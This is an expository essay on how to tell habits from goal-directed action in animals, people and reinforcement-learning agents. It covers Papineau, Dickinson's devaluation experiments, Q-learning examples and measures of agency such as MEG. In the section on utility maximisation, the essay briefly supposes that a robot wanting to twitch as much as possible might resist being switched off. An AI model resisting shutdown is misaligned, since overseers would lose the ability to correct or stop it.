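Papineau at first drew a sharp line between humans and other animals. In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (2001), he held that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach an end, while humans can also learn new means by observation. In *Human Minds*, he considers the simplest version of such a distinction, that animals do something for a result only in circumstances where they or their ancestors have already got that result by doing it, and he gives a counterexample from Pavlovian conditioning.

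A hungry dog approaches food when it sees it. If a bell has regularly preceded the food, the dog begins to approach at the sound of the bell alone, even if neither it nor its ancestors ever gained anything by approaching a bell. Papineau interprets this as an inference. On his reading, the dog's association represents that bells are followed by food, its older disposition represents that approaching food leads to eating, and the new response represents the conclusion that approaching when the bell sounds leads to eating. In Q-table terms, the dog now uses the row for food when it hears the bell, and the values in the table stay the same.

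The dog has only carried an old response over to a new signal, since approaching had led to eating before. The primate's behaviour needs a further explanation, which Papineau gives in a footnote. Animals come to want things that regularly precede a reward. If the hungry primate has acquired a desire for apples as such, its training has also taught it to shake trees when it desires apples. If the sight of a predator then triggers the same desire, the primate will shake the tree the first time it is threatened when it has no apples. The desire could also be innate. Another footnote describes a primate born with a desire for apples when threatened and a disposition to shake trees when it desires apples, each of which evolved for a separate reason. That primate could also do something none of its ancestors had done.

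Whether a creature can combine two facts therefore doesn't depend on whether its responses are inborn or learned. The primate's two inborn dispositions are unconnected if they come from separate drives for food and safety, but a shared desire for apples connects them. A plain Q-table that lists hunger and fear as separate states has no such connection, so learning alone doesn't give it an advantage over a primate born with the shared desire.

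### Carrying out an adaptation

On Papineau's argument, an instinct has a content that concerns food or safety. Instincts ultimately evolved because they helped animals leave descendants, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* that this doesn't make leaving descendants what animals want. Following the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, from whom he borrows his slogan, he holds that organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited rather than choosing actions by how well they serve fitness. Human beings like sugar and fat because those were scarce and valuable foods for their ancestors. They inherited the taste but not the purpose that explains it, so they still like these foods where both are cheap and eating too much is unhealthy.

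In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander (2011) makes a related point about a robot that moves around with a camera and fires a laser at anything it detects as blue enough. Someone who watched it destroy blue objects might decide that it was trying to rid the world of blue. But in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram instead of the projector. This has no effect, and the robot does the same on every later visit. Alexander concludes that the robot was carrying out a program that detects blue and fires, and was never minimising anything.

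As in the reversed game of tic-tac-toe, a single failure might show only that the robot doesn't know something, in this case about projectors. The repeated failures are better evidence, because nothing in the robot's program depends on whether a shot has reduced the amount of blue in the world. The robot is what Papineau calls an opportunist, because it has a condition and a response but no drive that a lack of blue could satisfy.

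Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that biologists introduced the concept of teleonomy, or evolved purposiveness, to separate the claim that evolution as a whole has no aim from the claim that the organisms it produces may behave in goal-directed ways. If they can, an organism that does not pursue fitness may still pursue something else. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with this. A person who eats a biscuit for its taste wants the biscuit, even though she is not trying to leave descendants.

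Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton move up and down in the water over the day in response to light. If this behaviour has a goal, it is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and experiments with artificial lights could confirm this. Okasha thinks selection probably favoured the movement for another benefit that goes with the light level, such as avoiding predators. The plankton's goal, if they have one, would then differ from the benefit for which the behaviour evolved.

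Okasha is cautious about attributing goals to plankton or to tadpoles growing into frogs. He doubts that observable behaviour alone can show whether they have goals, and suspects that people may group such processes together only because they all resemble a person pursuing an end. If they do share a real feature, he thinks the best candidate is an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. The representation need not be conscious. For example, a system could compare a stored representation of the end with its present state and act to reduce the difference. Alexander's robot has no such representation, because it responds only to how blue the picture is now.

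The goose is harder to classify because her sideways movements might involve comparing where the egg is with where it should be under her bill. Her pull does not involve such a comparison, since it continues after the egg vanishes. She could therefore represent where the egg should be under her bill without representing an egg in the nest.

Okasha also gives cases where the appearance of a goal misleads. *Portia* spiders scan the ground and then seem to follow a planned detour to their prey, often a long one that takes them out of sight of it. Experiments have shown that a spider picks its direction at each moment by a rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, as if they wanted the queen's offspring to grow up instead. Okasha says that such a bee "does not really want anything" and is responding to its hormones. Papineau would presumably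 say that if those hormones amount to a drive, the bee has a state that represents the drive's result. The disagreement is partly about what counts as representation, and more observations of bees would not resolve it.

A biologist explaining why the bee's behaviour evolved can still find it useful to talk about what the bee wants. Okasha defends this as a metaphor that works when all of an organism's traits contribute to its fitness, which is not always the case. A parasite, the liver fluke, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Most of what the ant does helps it survive and reproduce, but the climb helps the fluke get into a sheep. It would be wrong to explain the climb as part of the ant's pursuit of fitness.

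### Evaluation, storage and revision

Natural selection and learning from reward are similar in that individuals that leave more successful offspring come to dominate a habitat, and responses that bring more rewards come to dominate what an individual does in a given context (Killeen, 2018, *The non-Darwinian evolution of behavers and behaviors*). Killeen calls this unarguable but doubts how much of the variety of organisms and behaviour it explains. The two processes can still produce different things.

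| | Instinct | Q-table |
|---|---|---|
| What did the evaluating | Differences in how well the animal's ancestors survived and reproduced | The rewards the agent has received, together with its own earlier estimates |
| What the evaluation applied to | Whole animals, with all their traits at once | One action in one state at a time |
| What the agent stores | A link from a stimulus, and perhaps a drive, to a response | A number for every action in every state, including actions it no longer takes |
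| What a lifetime can revise | Details that the response leaves open, such as which nest needs food | Any number whose state and action the agent tries again |

The second part of the Q-table's evaluation, the value of the resulting state, has no close counterpart in natural selection. When the primate shook the tree by accident, shaking gained value at once because the primate already rated the resulting state highly. An inborn tendency to shake trees when threatened could spread only if animals that had it survived and reproduced more than others.

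One agent in the maze has an inborn rule to go left at A. Selection favoured the rule because going left led to the better food, but the agent inherited only the rule. A Q-learning agent in the same maze has a value of 9 for going left and 3.6 for going right. If the reward from the cheese falls from 10 to 3, going left is worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The Q-learning agent keeps going left for six more runs, until its value for going left has fallen to about 3.4, and on the seventh run it goes right. It can switch because it kept a value for the action it had rejected. The agent with the inborn rule keeps going left for the rest of its life because it has no stored values to compare.

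Whether a response is inborn doesn't determine whether the agent has action values. A learned policy table contains no action values, and natural selection could in principle produce an animal born with a complete set of them. So anyone who claims that a Q-learning agent has preferences and a goose does not should say whether the reason is that the agent learned its responses or that it has a number for each alternative.

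In an animal that learns from reward, natural selection has also helped determine what counts as a reward. If sweetness is rewarding from birth, the animal can update the value of each way of getting sugar it tries, but this learning cannot stop sweetness from being rewarding, even when sugar is shortening the animal's life.

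## Which experiments tell a habit from the pursuit of a goal?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. In the second case, the food explains how the rat learned to press but not why it presses now. The rat would look equally purposeful in both cases, so psychologists distinguish them by changing how much the rat values the food, or whether pressing still produces it, and seeing whether the pressing changes. Researchers can run the same tests on a Q-learning agent.

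### A belief and a desire

These experiments rest on the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from the lecture course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes the 2016 version. An action is goal-directed if it results from a representation of the causal relation between the action and its outcome, together with a representation of the outcome's current value, and if the two combine in a way that makes the action a sensible means to the outcome. The lecture notes compare these representations to a belief and a desire. Someone who fills a friend's glass believes that pouring will fill it and wants it full. A habit, on this account, is a connection between a stimulus and an action, strengthened by past rewards. It does not depend on what the agent currently wants or currently believes the action will bring about.

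In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned this into two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must depend on a belief that it causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and on the animal's present desire for that outcome (the desire criterion). Experimenters can test the belief by changing whether the action produces the outcome, and the desire by changing what the outcome is worth to the animal.

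Even an animal that approaches food can fail a test for pursuing a goal. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed the signal. The experimenters then withheld food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. This cycle occurred twice in forty trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that such animals might still believe that approaching works, because they sometimes get food. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon got food by not pecking, and that getting food this way restored the pecking.

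The pigeon's pecking depends on the signal predicting food, whether or not pecking has led to food. A Q-learning agent would do better once it had tried holding back, because its value for pecking would fall to 0 while its value for holding back stayed high. So the pigeon's failure does not show what a Q-learning agent lacks.

Heyes and Dickinson acknowledge that an animal can also fail the test because the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. For example, when hungry rats become thirsty, they change how much they want sugar water only if they have previously had both the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might wrongly conclude from a rat's unchanged behaviour that it has no desire for sugar water. Heyes and Dickinson still think that researchers need some test that an animal can fail, because otherwise, they argue, people could explain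 even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what the sunflower wants.

### Spoiling the food

The standard test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the lever food and others after they ate the free food. Both groups learned to dislike the food that had preceded their illness, but the rats that disliked the lever food later pressed the lever less than the others did.

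The lever produced no food during this test. If it had, a rat pressing from habit would have received food that now disgusted it and could have learned from this to press less, even if it had never anticipated the food. Without food, rats in both groups gradually press less, so a larger drop in one group has to come from combining what the rats learned at the lever with what they learned about the food elsewhere. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that this requires knowing that pressing produces the food and using the food's current value to decide whether to press.

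In 1982, Adams reported that the result depended on the amount of training. Pairing the food with illness reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500. Psychologists took this as evidence that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that repetition itself does not cause habits. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences the amount of food changing with how much it presses. Experimenters can also weaken the link between pressing and food early in training. If food comes after a certain number of presses, a rat that presses faster eats more. If food becomes available only after a certain time, pressing faster earns little extra. Rats trained in the second way tend to reduce their pressing less when the food is spoiled, even without long training.

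The contrast between actions and habits is also less sharp than the 1982 result suggests. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), lowered the food's value by making rats less hungry. This did not detectably reduce pressing unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets while they were not hungry. Apparently they had to learn from eating the pellets that they were worth less in that state. In heavily trained rats, this experience at first seemed to make no difference, but it had an effect in a final experiment where they got more of it. So a rat that seems to act out of habit in one test may still be sensitive to the food's value in another.

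### Breaking the link

A matching test for the belief criterion, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome as good as before but removes or reverses the action's influence on it. Researchers measure that influence by comparing how likely the outcome is with and without the action:

ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome without the action)

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López et al., 2025) trained people to press keys for coins. During training, pressing in a given second brought coins 60% of the time and not pressing brought none, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought coins 60% of the time, but not pressing now brought them 90% of the time, so ΔP was −0.3. Someone pressing to get more coins should have stopped.

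Experimenters cannot withhold the outcome in this test, because the agent has to experience the new relation to learn about it. This means a Q-learning agent can adapt too. If it sometimes refrains from pressing, the value it assigns to refraining rises as the coins arrive. Eventual adaptation is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a belief about what pressing causes. The Q-learning agent in the maze adapted to the swapped passages in the same way, after a single random step.

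### Devaluation in the maze

Devaluation distinguishes the Q-learning agent from the planner more clearly. The trained agent in the maze has a value of 9 for going left to the cheese at B and 3.6 for going right to the water at C. An experimenter spoils the cheese, so eating it brings a reward of 0, and repeatedly puts the agent directly into B. With α = 0.5, each taste halves Q(B,eat), from 10 to 5, then to 2.5, and so on until it is nearly 0. The agent has not been at A meanwhile, so Q(A,Left) is still 9.

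The experimenter then returns the agent to A. It goes left and arrives at B, where the best entry is now 0. The move itself brings no reward, so the new estimate for going left is also 0, and Q(A,Left) falls halfway to 0.

| Choice at A | Q(A,Left) | Q(A,Right) | Q-learning agent goes | Planner goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.6 | Left | Right |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | Left | Right |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.6 | Right | Right |

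The planner goes right immediately because it has updated its score for eating at B and its model includes the passage from A to B. The Q-learning agent has learned just as thoroughly that the cheese is bad, but it still goes left because nothing in its table connects going left with the cheese.

Removing the cheese during the test would not stop the Q-learning agent from learning, because the agent revises its value for going left when it reaches B, before it eats. Only its first choice depends entirely on what it learned before the test. An experimenter who averaged over ten choices might conclude that the agent was mostly sensitive to the cheese's worth.

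The test also answers the puzzle of the two worlds with the same Q-table in terms of behaviour. In the second world, going left ends the run with a separate reward, so spoiling the cheese gives an agent no reason to stop going left. A planner would therefore go right in the first world and left in the second. The two Q-learning agents both go left on their first choice, which is a mistake only in the first world.

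A model-free agent can pass the devaluation test if it stores its past experiences and replays them. Suppose the agent tastes the spoiled cheese and then twice replays a memory of going from A to B. Q(A,Left) falls to 2.25 before the agent returns to A, so its first choice there is to go right. It has combined the two facts in advance, but it still chooses by comparing stored numbers. Rats have time for such replay between becoming ill and returning to the lever, so the devaluation result alone doesn't show that they think about the food when they decide whether to press.

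### Habits as model-free learning

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses both methods. They identified the habit system with model-free learning, which stores values like those in a Q-table, and the goal-directed system with model-based planning. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) notes that habits and model-free learning both depend on past rewards rather than on present goals and predictions of an action's outcome. The maze agent's first choice after devaluation looks like that of a heavily trained rat.

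Their theory also offers an explanation of why training produces habits. Each system estimates the values of actions and how uncertain those estimates are, and the more certain system controls behaviour. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about an outcome can change the value of every action that leads to it, but searching through possible futures introduces errors. Stored values are unreliable at first but improve with practice, so the system that uses them can eventually control behaviour.

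Devaluation gives only a few informative choices per participant. The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is designed to distinguish the two kinds of learning over many choices. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a version in which participants first choose between two spaceships. One ship goes to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet otherwise. The other ship has the reverse odds. On each planet, the participant chooses between two aliens, each with a chance of giving treasure. These chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

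Trials on which a ship goes to its less usual planet help distinguish a simple model-free learner from a planner. Suppose someone takes the ship that usually goes to red, lands on blue and finds treasure there. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to take the same ship again because taking it led to a reward, while a planner becomes more likely to take the other ship because it goes to blue more often. If the planner's value for blue rises by 0.1, its value for the other ship rises by 0.07, but its value for the ship it took rises by only 0.03.

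People behave like a mixture of the two. They tend to repeat a choice that led to treasure, but their next choice also depends on whether the ship went to its usual planet. Kool and colleagues report that people showed almost no sign of planning on trials where they also had to hold numbers in memory. Disrupting a region at the front of the brain involved in cognitive control also made people rely more on model-free learning.

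The task does not measure habit directly. Kool and colleagues simulated agents ranging from purely model-free to purely model-based and found that planning did not consistently increase reward, so people who don't plan in this task may have no incentive to. Akam, Costa and Dayan showed in 2015 that an agent can also appear to plan without planning. If it treats the location of the last reward as part of its current state, it can learn from reward alone to choose much as a planner would.

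### Habits without values

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that identifying habits with model-free learning is a mistake. A model-free agent chooses an action because it expects more reward from that action than from the alternatives. On their account, a habit needs no such expectation, because people and animals become more likely to do what they have often done in a situation, whether or not it was rewarding. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig set out the full theory in *Habits without Values* (2019).

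In their model, each action in each situation has a habit strength, H. After every choice, the strength of the chosen action moves a fraction of the way towards 1, and the strengths of the alternatives move the same fraction towards 0:

H(s,a) := H(s,a) + α_H[c − H(s,a)]

Here c is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, and α_H is the habit learning rate. Reward does not appear in the rule. If the maze agent goes left twenty times with α_H = 0.1, its habit strength for going left rises from 0 to about 0.88. If it then goes left to the spoiled cheese, the strength rises again, to 0.89, although the same trip halves the Q-learning agent's Q(A,Left).

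Such a habit needs something else to establish and break it. In the model, a separate goal-directed system learns values, and the agent chooses by a weighted combination of values and habit strengths. In one simulation, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did, but after 1,000 trials the probabilities switched. The goal-directed system soon assigned B a higher value, but the habit system kept favouring A until the agent had chosen B consistently for some time. The model therefore reproduces the persistence that follows long training, even though its habits have no values attached.

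Miller and colleagues also cite evidence from the brain. Disabling a brain region can make an animal's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, depending on the region. But studies that look for model-free and model-based learning find largely overlapping activity, mostly in regions linked to goal-directed behaviour. Miller and colleagues therefore propose that both kinds of learning belong to a value-based, goal-directed system and that habits belong to a separate one.

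Recent experiments support a role for repetition in forming habits. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent choices led to stronger habits at test, and these had little relation to value-based measures of habit. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) connects such results to Edward Thorndike's century-old "law of exercise", which is less famous than his law that reward strengthens actions. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), a model fitted to people's choices and reaction times indicated that habits grew through repetition alone. These findings make Q-learning a poor model of at least some habits, though a tendency to repeat choices in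 a short experiment may differ from what keeps a rat pressing a lever for food that made it ill.

If Miller and colleagues are right, they also weaken an argument that habits have aims. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* argues that a habitual action is still directed at an outcome, because rewarding outcomes strengthened the habit and habits exist to produce such outcomes. That reasoning fails if repetition strengthens a habit regardless of the outcome. A person can also repeat a useless movement until it becomes a habit, which counts against the reply that a habit inherits its direction from the goal-directed choices that established it.

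Their classification is less convincing for Q-learning. Its stored values distinguish it from a habit in Miller's sense, which is mere repetition, but choosing by expected reward does not make it goal-directed in Dickinson's sense. Dickinson's definition requires the agent to represent what its action causes and what that outcome is worth now. When the maze agent goes left, it has an up-to-date value for the cheese but does not represent that going left leads to it. Whether its stored values amount to preferences is a separate question.

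### Looking for habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had turned people's actions into habits in a laboratory through long training. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some people for one day and others for three, and then let each person eat one of the snacks until they were full of it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing.

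De Wit and colleagues failed to find such an effect in five experiments, two of them attempts to repeat Tricomi's. In one of the other three, 74 students learned to press foot pedals in response to signals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. They had either two or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students it was safe. Continuing to press the pedal for that wrist would have suggested a habit, but extra practice did not make students more likely to do so. Earlier studies had found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder persist more in such tests. De Wit and colleagues suggest that this reflects weaker goal-directed control rather than stronger habits, since the amount of practice does not seem to affect the results of these tests.

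Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. They found that most participants hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill, even with only a day's training, and suggested that the task created habits so quickly that further training had no effect. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation, that some participants still wanted the snack. Participants knew they would not have to eat it straight away, so they might have been saving it for later.

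To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money. They trained 107 people for one or three days, then told them that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Most participants adjusted their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 with longer training and 31 of the 55 with less. Those who adjusted less tended to rate the picture that now lost them money as less unpleasant, and a reanalysis of both earlier teams' data found a similar relation. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so they cannot account for everyone who persisted. But they show why an experimenter has to check that each participant has stopped wanting the outcome before calling the behaviour a habit.

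Breaking the link between action and outcome has not worked better. In the first of Molinero and colleagues' three experiments, 50 people had four times as much practice with one signal as with another. During training, they pressed in about 90% of the available seconds for both signals. When pressing became the worse option, they pressed in 38% of the seconds for the heavily practised signal and 36% for the other. None of the three experiments found that extra practice made people more persistent.

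A study outside the laboratory found a clearer effect of training. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave 133 people a smartphone game in which they could look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Each visit had a small cost. On the third day for some and the tenth for others, the game announced that their warehouse was full, so any more gold found that day would be worthless. Gera and colleagues' statistical model implies that, compared with the day before, visits fell by about 88% in people with short training and by 77% and 72% in the two groups with longer training. The difference is in the expected direction, but a separate score of how much each person adapted showed no difference between short and long training.

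Time pressure may reveal habits that ordinary tests miss. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned a response and then had to replace it with another. When people had to answer very quickly, they often gave the old response, but the same people gave the new one when they had longer to prepare. Well-practised participants in the slower experiments may therefore have had habits too, but had enough time to override them.

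## Can behaviour alone show that an agent has a goal?

An experimenter who spoils a rat's food already suspects that the rat presses the lever to get that food, but someone who can only watch an agent has to work out which outcome, if any, it is pursuing. Every possible behaviour fits some goal, so finding a goal that fits is easier than telling whether the agent actually has it.

### A reward for every policy

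Take any policy π that picks one action in each state, and define a reward that pays 1 for that action and 0 for any other:

R(s,a) = 1 if a = π(s), otherwise 0

Suppose that runs never end. An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, the maximum, so π is optimal. An agent that takes a different action receives 0 at that step and can never make up the loss. With γ = 0.9, following π forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Taking another action once and then returning to π is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. One can therefore turn any policy table into a Q-table by writing 10 beside the listed action in each state and 9 beside the others.

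If runs can end, this reward may encourage delay. Suppose π leaves through a door, which ends the run and earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that first steps away from the door earns 0 for that step, then 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for following π back and out. A reward of 0 for π's action and −1 for any other fixes this, because π then earns 0 however long the run lasts, and deviating from π always earns less. If π chooses at random among several actions, the reward can treat all of them as correct. π is then still optimal, but so are policies that favour some of those actions over others.

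An even simpler reward, zero everywhere, is consistent with any behaviour because no policy can do better than any other. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall this old result in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. The reward built from π looks more like a real goal because other policies score worse under it.

Shah used this construction to dispute a conclusion that some readers had drawn from arguments in AI safety, that a very intelligent agent must pursue goals. Those arguments use examples such as an agent that would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa and a third to swap cocoa for tea. It can end up with the tea it started with and three pennies fewer. A very intelligent agent would avoid such losses, and the arguments suggest that it will therefore act as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, which gives a score to everything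 that might happen. Shah replied that this doesn't mean it pursues goals, because every agent maximises some utility function if the function can score whole histories, including the agent's own actions. As Grace notes, others had made this point before him.

His example is a robot that constantly twitches, perhaps because a random number generator drives its motors. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes, when it makes them. But a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would look after its battery and might resist anyone who tried to switch it off. This robot does neither. If it breaks down, an observer can revise the function to give 1 to breaking down at that moment. The function fits only because the observer writes it after seeing what the robot does, so it never helps her predict the next twitch.

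One remedy is to allow rewards only for where the agent ends up, not for its actions. Many policies then fit no reward except a trivial one. Suppose an agent walks round three cells forever, although it could stop in any of them. If some cells were worth more than others, stopping in the best one would be better than walking. If all three were worth the same, stopping would be just as good. So walking in circles is never the only best policy, whatever the cells are worth. But this remedy also excludes goals that people have. A runner doing laps wants to run laps, and does not care about being at any particular point on the track.

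### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different test, based on how one predicts what a system will do. In the physical stance, one calculates from its parts and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. In the intentional stance, one treats it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy those desires. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues take Dennett's view to be that attributing a goal is justified to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour.

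On this view, an agent has a goal if a short description of the goal predicts behaviour that would otherwise take a long description, even if the goal isn't a separate part of the mechanism. The tic-tac-toe table player qualifies, because the rules and the assumption that it wants to win can replace thousands of table entries. The reward built from π fails this test, because writing it down takes as much information as writing down π. "It wants to twitch" also fails, because it is short but predicts nothing beyond "it twitches".

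*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the stance with a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is easier to use. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can play at a high level by responding to the board, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so by this standard a reactive system can have a goal.

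### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device directly, by a rule that maps its inputs to outputs. They describe an agent by what it is trying to maximise, and derive its behaviour from that. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all candidate goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over all candidate devices. Each average can give more weight to simpler descriptions.

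A simplified example shows how quickly the evidence can build up. Suppose a maze has 25 cells, with exactly one route between any two of them. In every cell, the agent can try to move in any of four directions, though walls block some of them. An observer places the agent in each of 20 cells and notes its first move. Every move is on the route to the same cell. The 20 starting cells include all of that cell's neighbours, so no other destination fits the moves.

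Suppose the agent seeks one of the 25 cells, each equally likely to be its destination. The right destination predicts all 20 moves with certainty, so the observed moves have a probability of 1/25. If the agent moves arbitrarily, each move has a probability of 1/4, and all 20 together have a probability of 4⁻²⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The observed moves are therefore about 44 billion times as probable if the agent seeks a cell as they are if it moves arbitrarily. The hypothesis that the agent's goal is to make exactly those 20 moves does no better than arbitrary moves, because there are 4²⁰ equally specific goals of that kind.

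A single wrong move would rule out a goal-seeker that never errs, so Orseau and colleagues let their agents make mistakes at an unknown rate and average over all possible rates. In the maze, this lowers the odds in favour of a goal to about 2 billion to 1 when every move is right. When one move out of 20 is wrong, the odds are still more than 30 million to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices determined each move from what was directly in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

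| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

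The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. The second row seems to conflict with Shah's view that a robot that escapes mazes by following the wall is somewhat goal-directed. But Orseau and colleagues did not include reaching an exit among the goals they considered, so their method could not have attributed that goal to the triangle.

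They also describe a version that considers every device a computer could simulate. This makes the distinction between agents and devices much less clear, because one such device is a program that works out the best action for a goal and takes it. Describing an agent as this kind of device lengthens the description by only a fixed amount, however complicated the agent's behaviour. To keep the two categories apart, they suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to compute.

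### Measuring the strength of a goal

MacDermott and colleagues ask how strongly an agent's behaviour points to a goal. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function, they consider a range of agents from completely random to perfectly competent, set by a number β. At β = 0, an agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it favours better actions more strongly. Apart from its level of success, each agent in the range is as random as possible. They then find the value of β that best predicts the real agent and compare its predictions with random guessing:

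MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β(a|s) is the probability that the model agent would take the action the real agent took, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the real agent's decisions. E is the average over the real agent's behaviour.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle with cheese on its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model agent also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. For random guessing it is −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. The maximum MEG for one choice between two actions is 0.69. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese reaches this maximum, as does one that always moves away, because both patterns are equally unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give a negative score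 to the mouse that always moves away.

In the tree-shaped maze, each correct move adds ln 4, about 1.39, to MEG, so 20 moves add 27.7. This is the logarithm of 4²⁰, which is how many times more probable the moves are if the agent is heading for the right destination than if it moves arbitrarily. The Bayesian calculation gave 44 billion, whose logarithm is lower, 24.5, because it also divided by 25, the number of possible goals. MEG makes no such adjustment. If the utility function is unknown, it uses whichever candidate predicts the behaviour best.

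An expressive enough set of candidate reward functions would include the one that π defines, and every policy that never chooses at random would then get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which variables the utility function may depend on, and leaving out the agent's own actions. A robot that always makes the same twitch gets the maximum score if the utility function depends on its twitches, but scores 0 if the function depends only on something the twitches cannot affect. The zero score follows from their proof that an agent cannot be goal-directed towards a utility function it has no influence on.

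They also tested how the difficulty of a goal affects the score, using a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target area, an optimal agent's MEG for reaching it fell, because more policies would have succeeded. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that gave the highest MEG. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so its behaviour also fitted the harder goal of reaching only those squares. The search therefore found a narrower goal than the one the agent was actually rewarded for.

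### Choosing a frame

Both methods depend on what the observer decides to consider. In another of Orseau and colleagues' tests, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned before reaching it and went to the green one. When their model allowed agents to change goals along the way, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle was an agent. Their figures for a model with fixed goals imply odds of about a trillion to 1 that it was a device.

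Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in light of that goal. To apply these conditions, an observer must first decide where the boundary lies, which changes in behaviour count as adapting, and so on. Abel and colleagues call this set of decisions a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock, unless some further principle rules out these goals as meaningless.

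Their point about adaptation applies directly to reactive agents. One can describe a fixed policy as adapting, because it gives different actions in different states, or as never adapting, because it always gives the same action in the same state. A Q-learning agent changes its behaviour after enough bad results if the system's boundary includes the learning rule, but never if it includes only the finished table.

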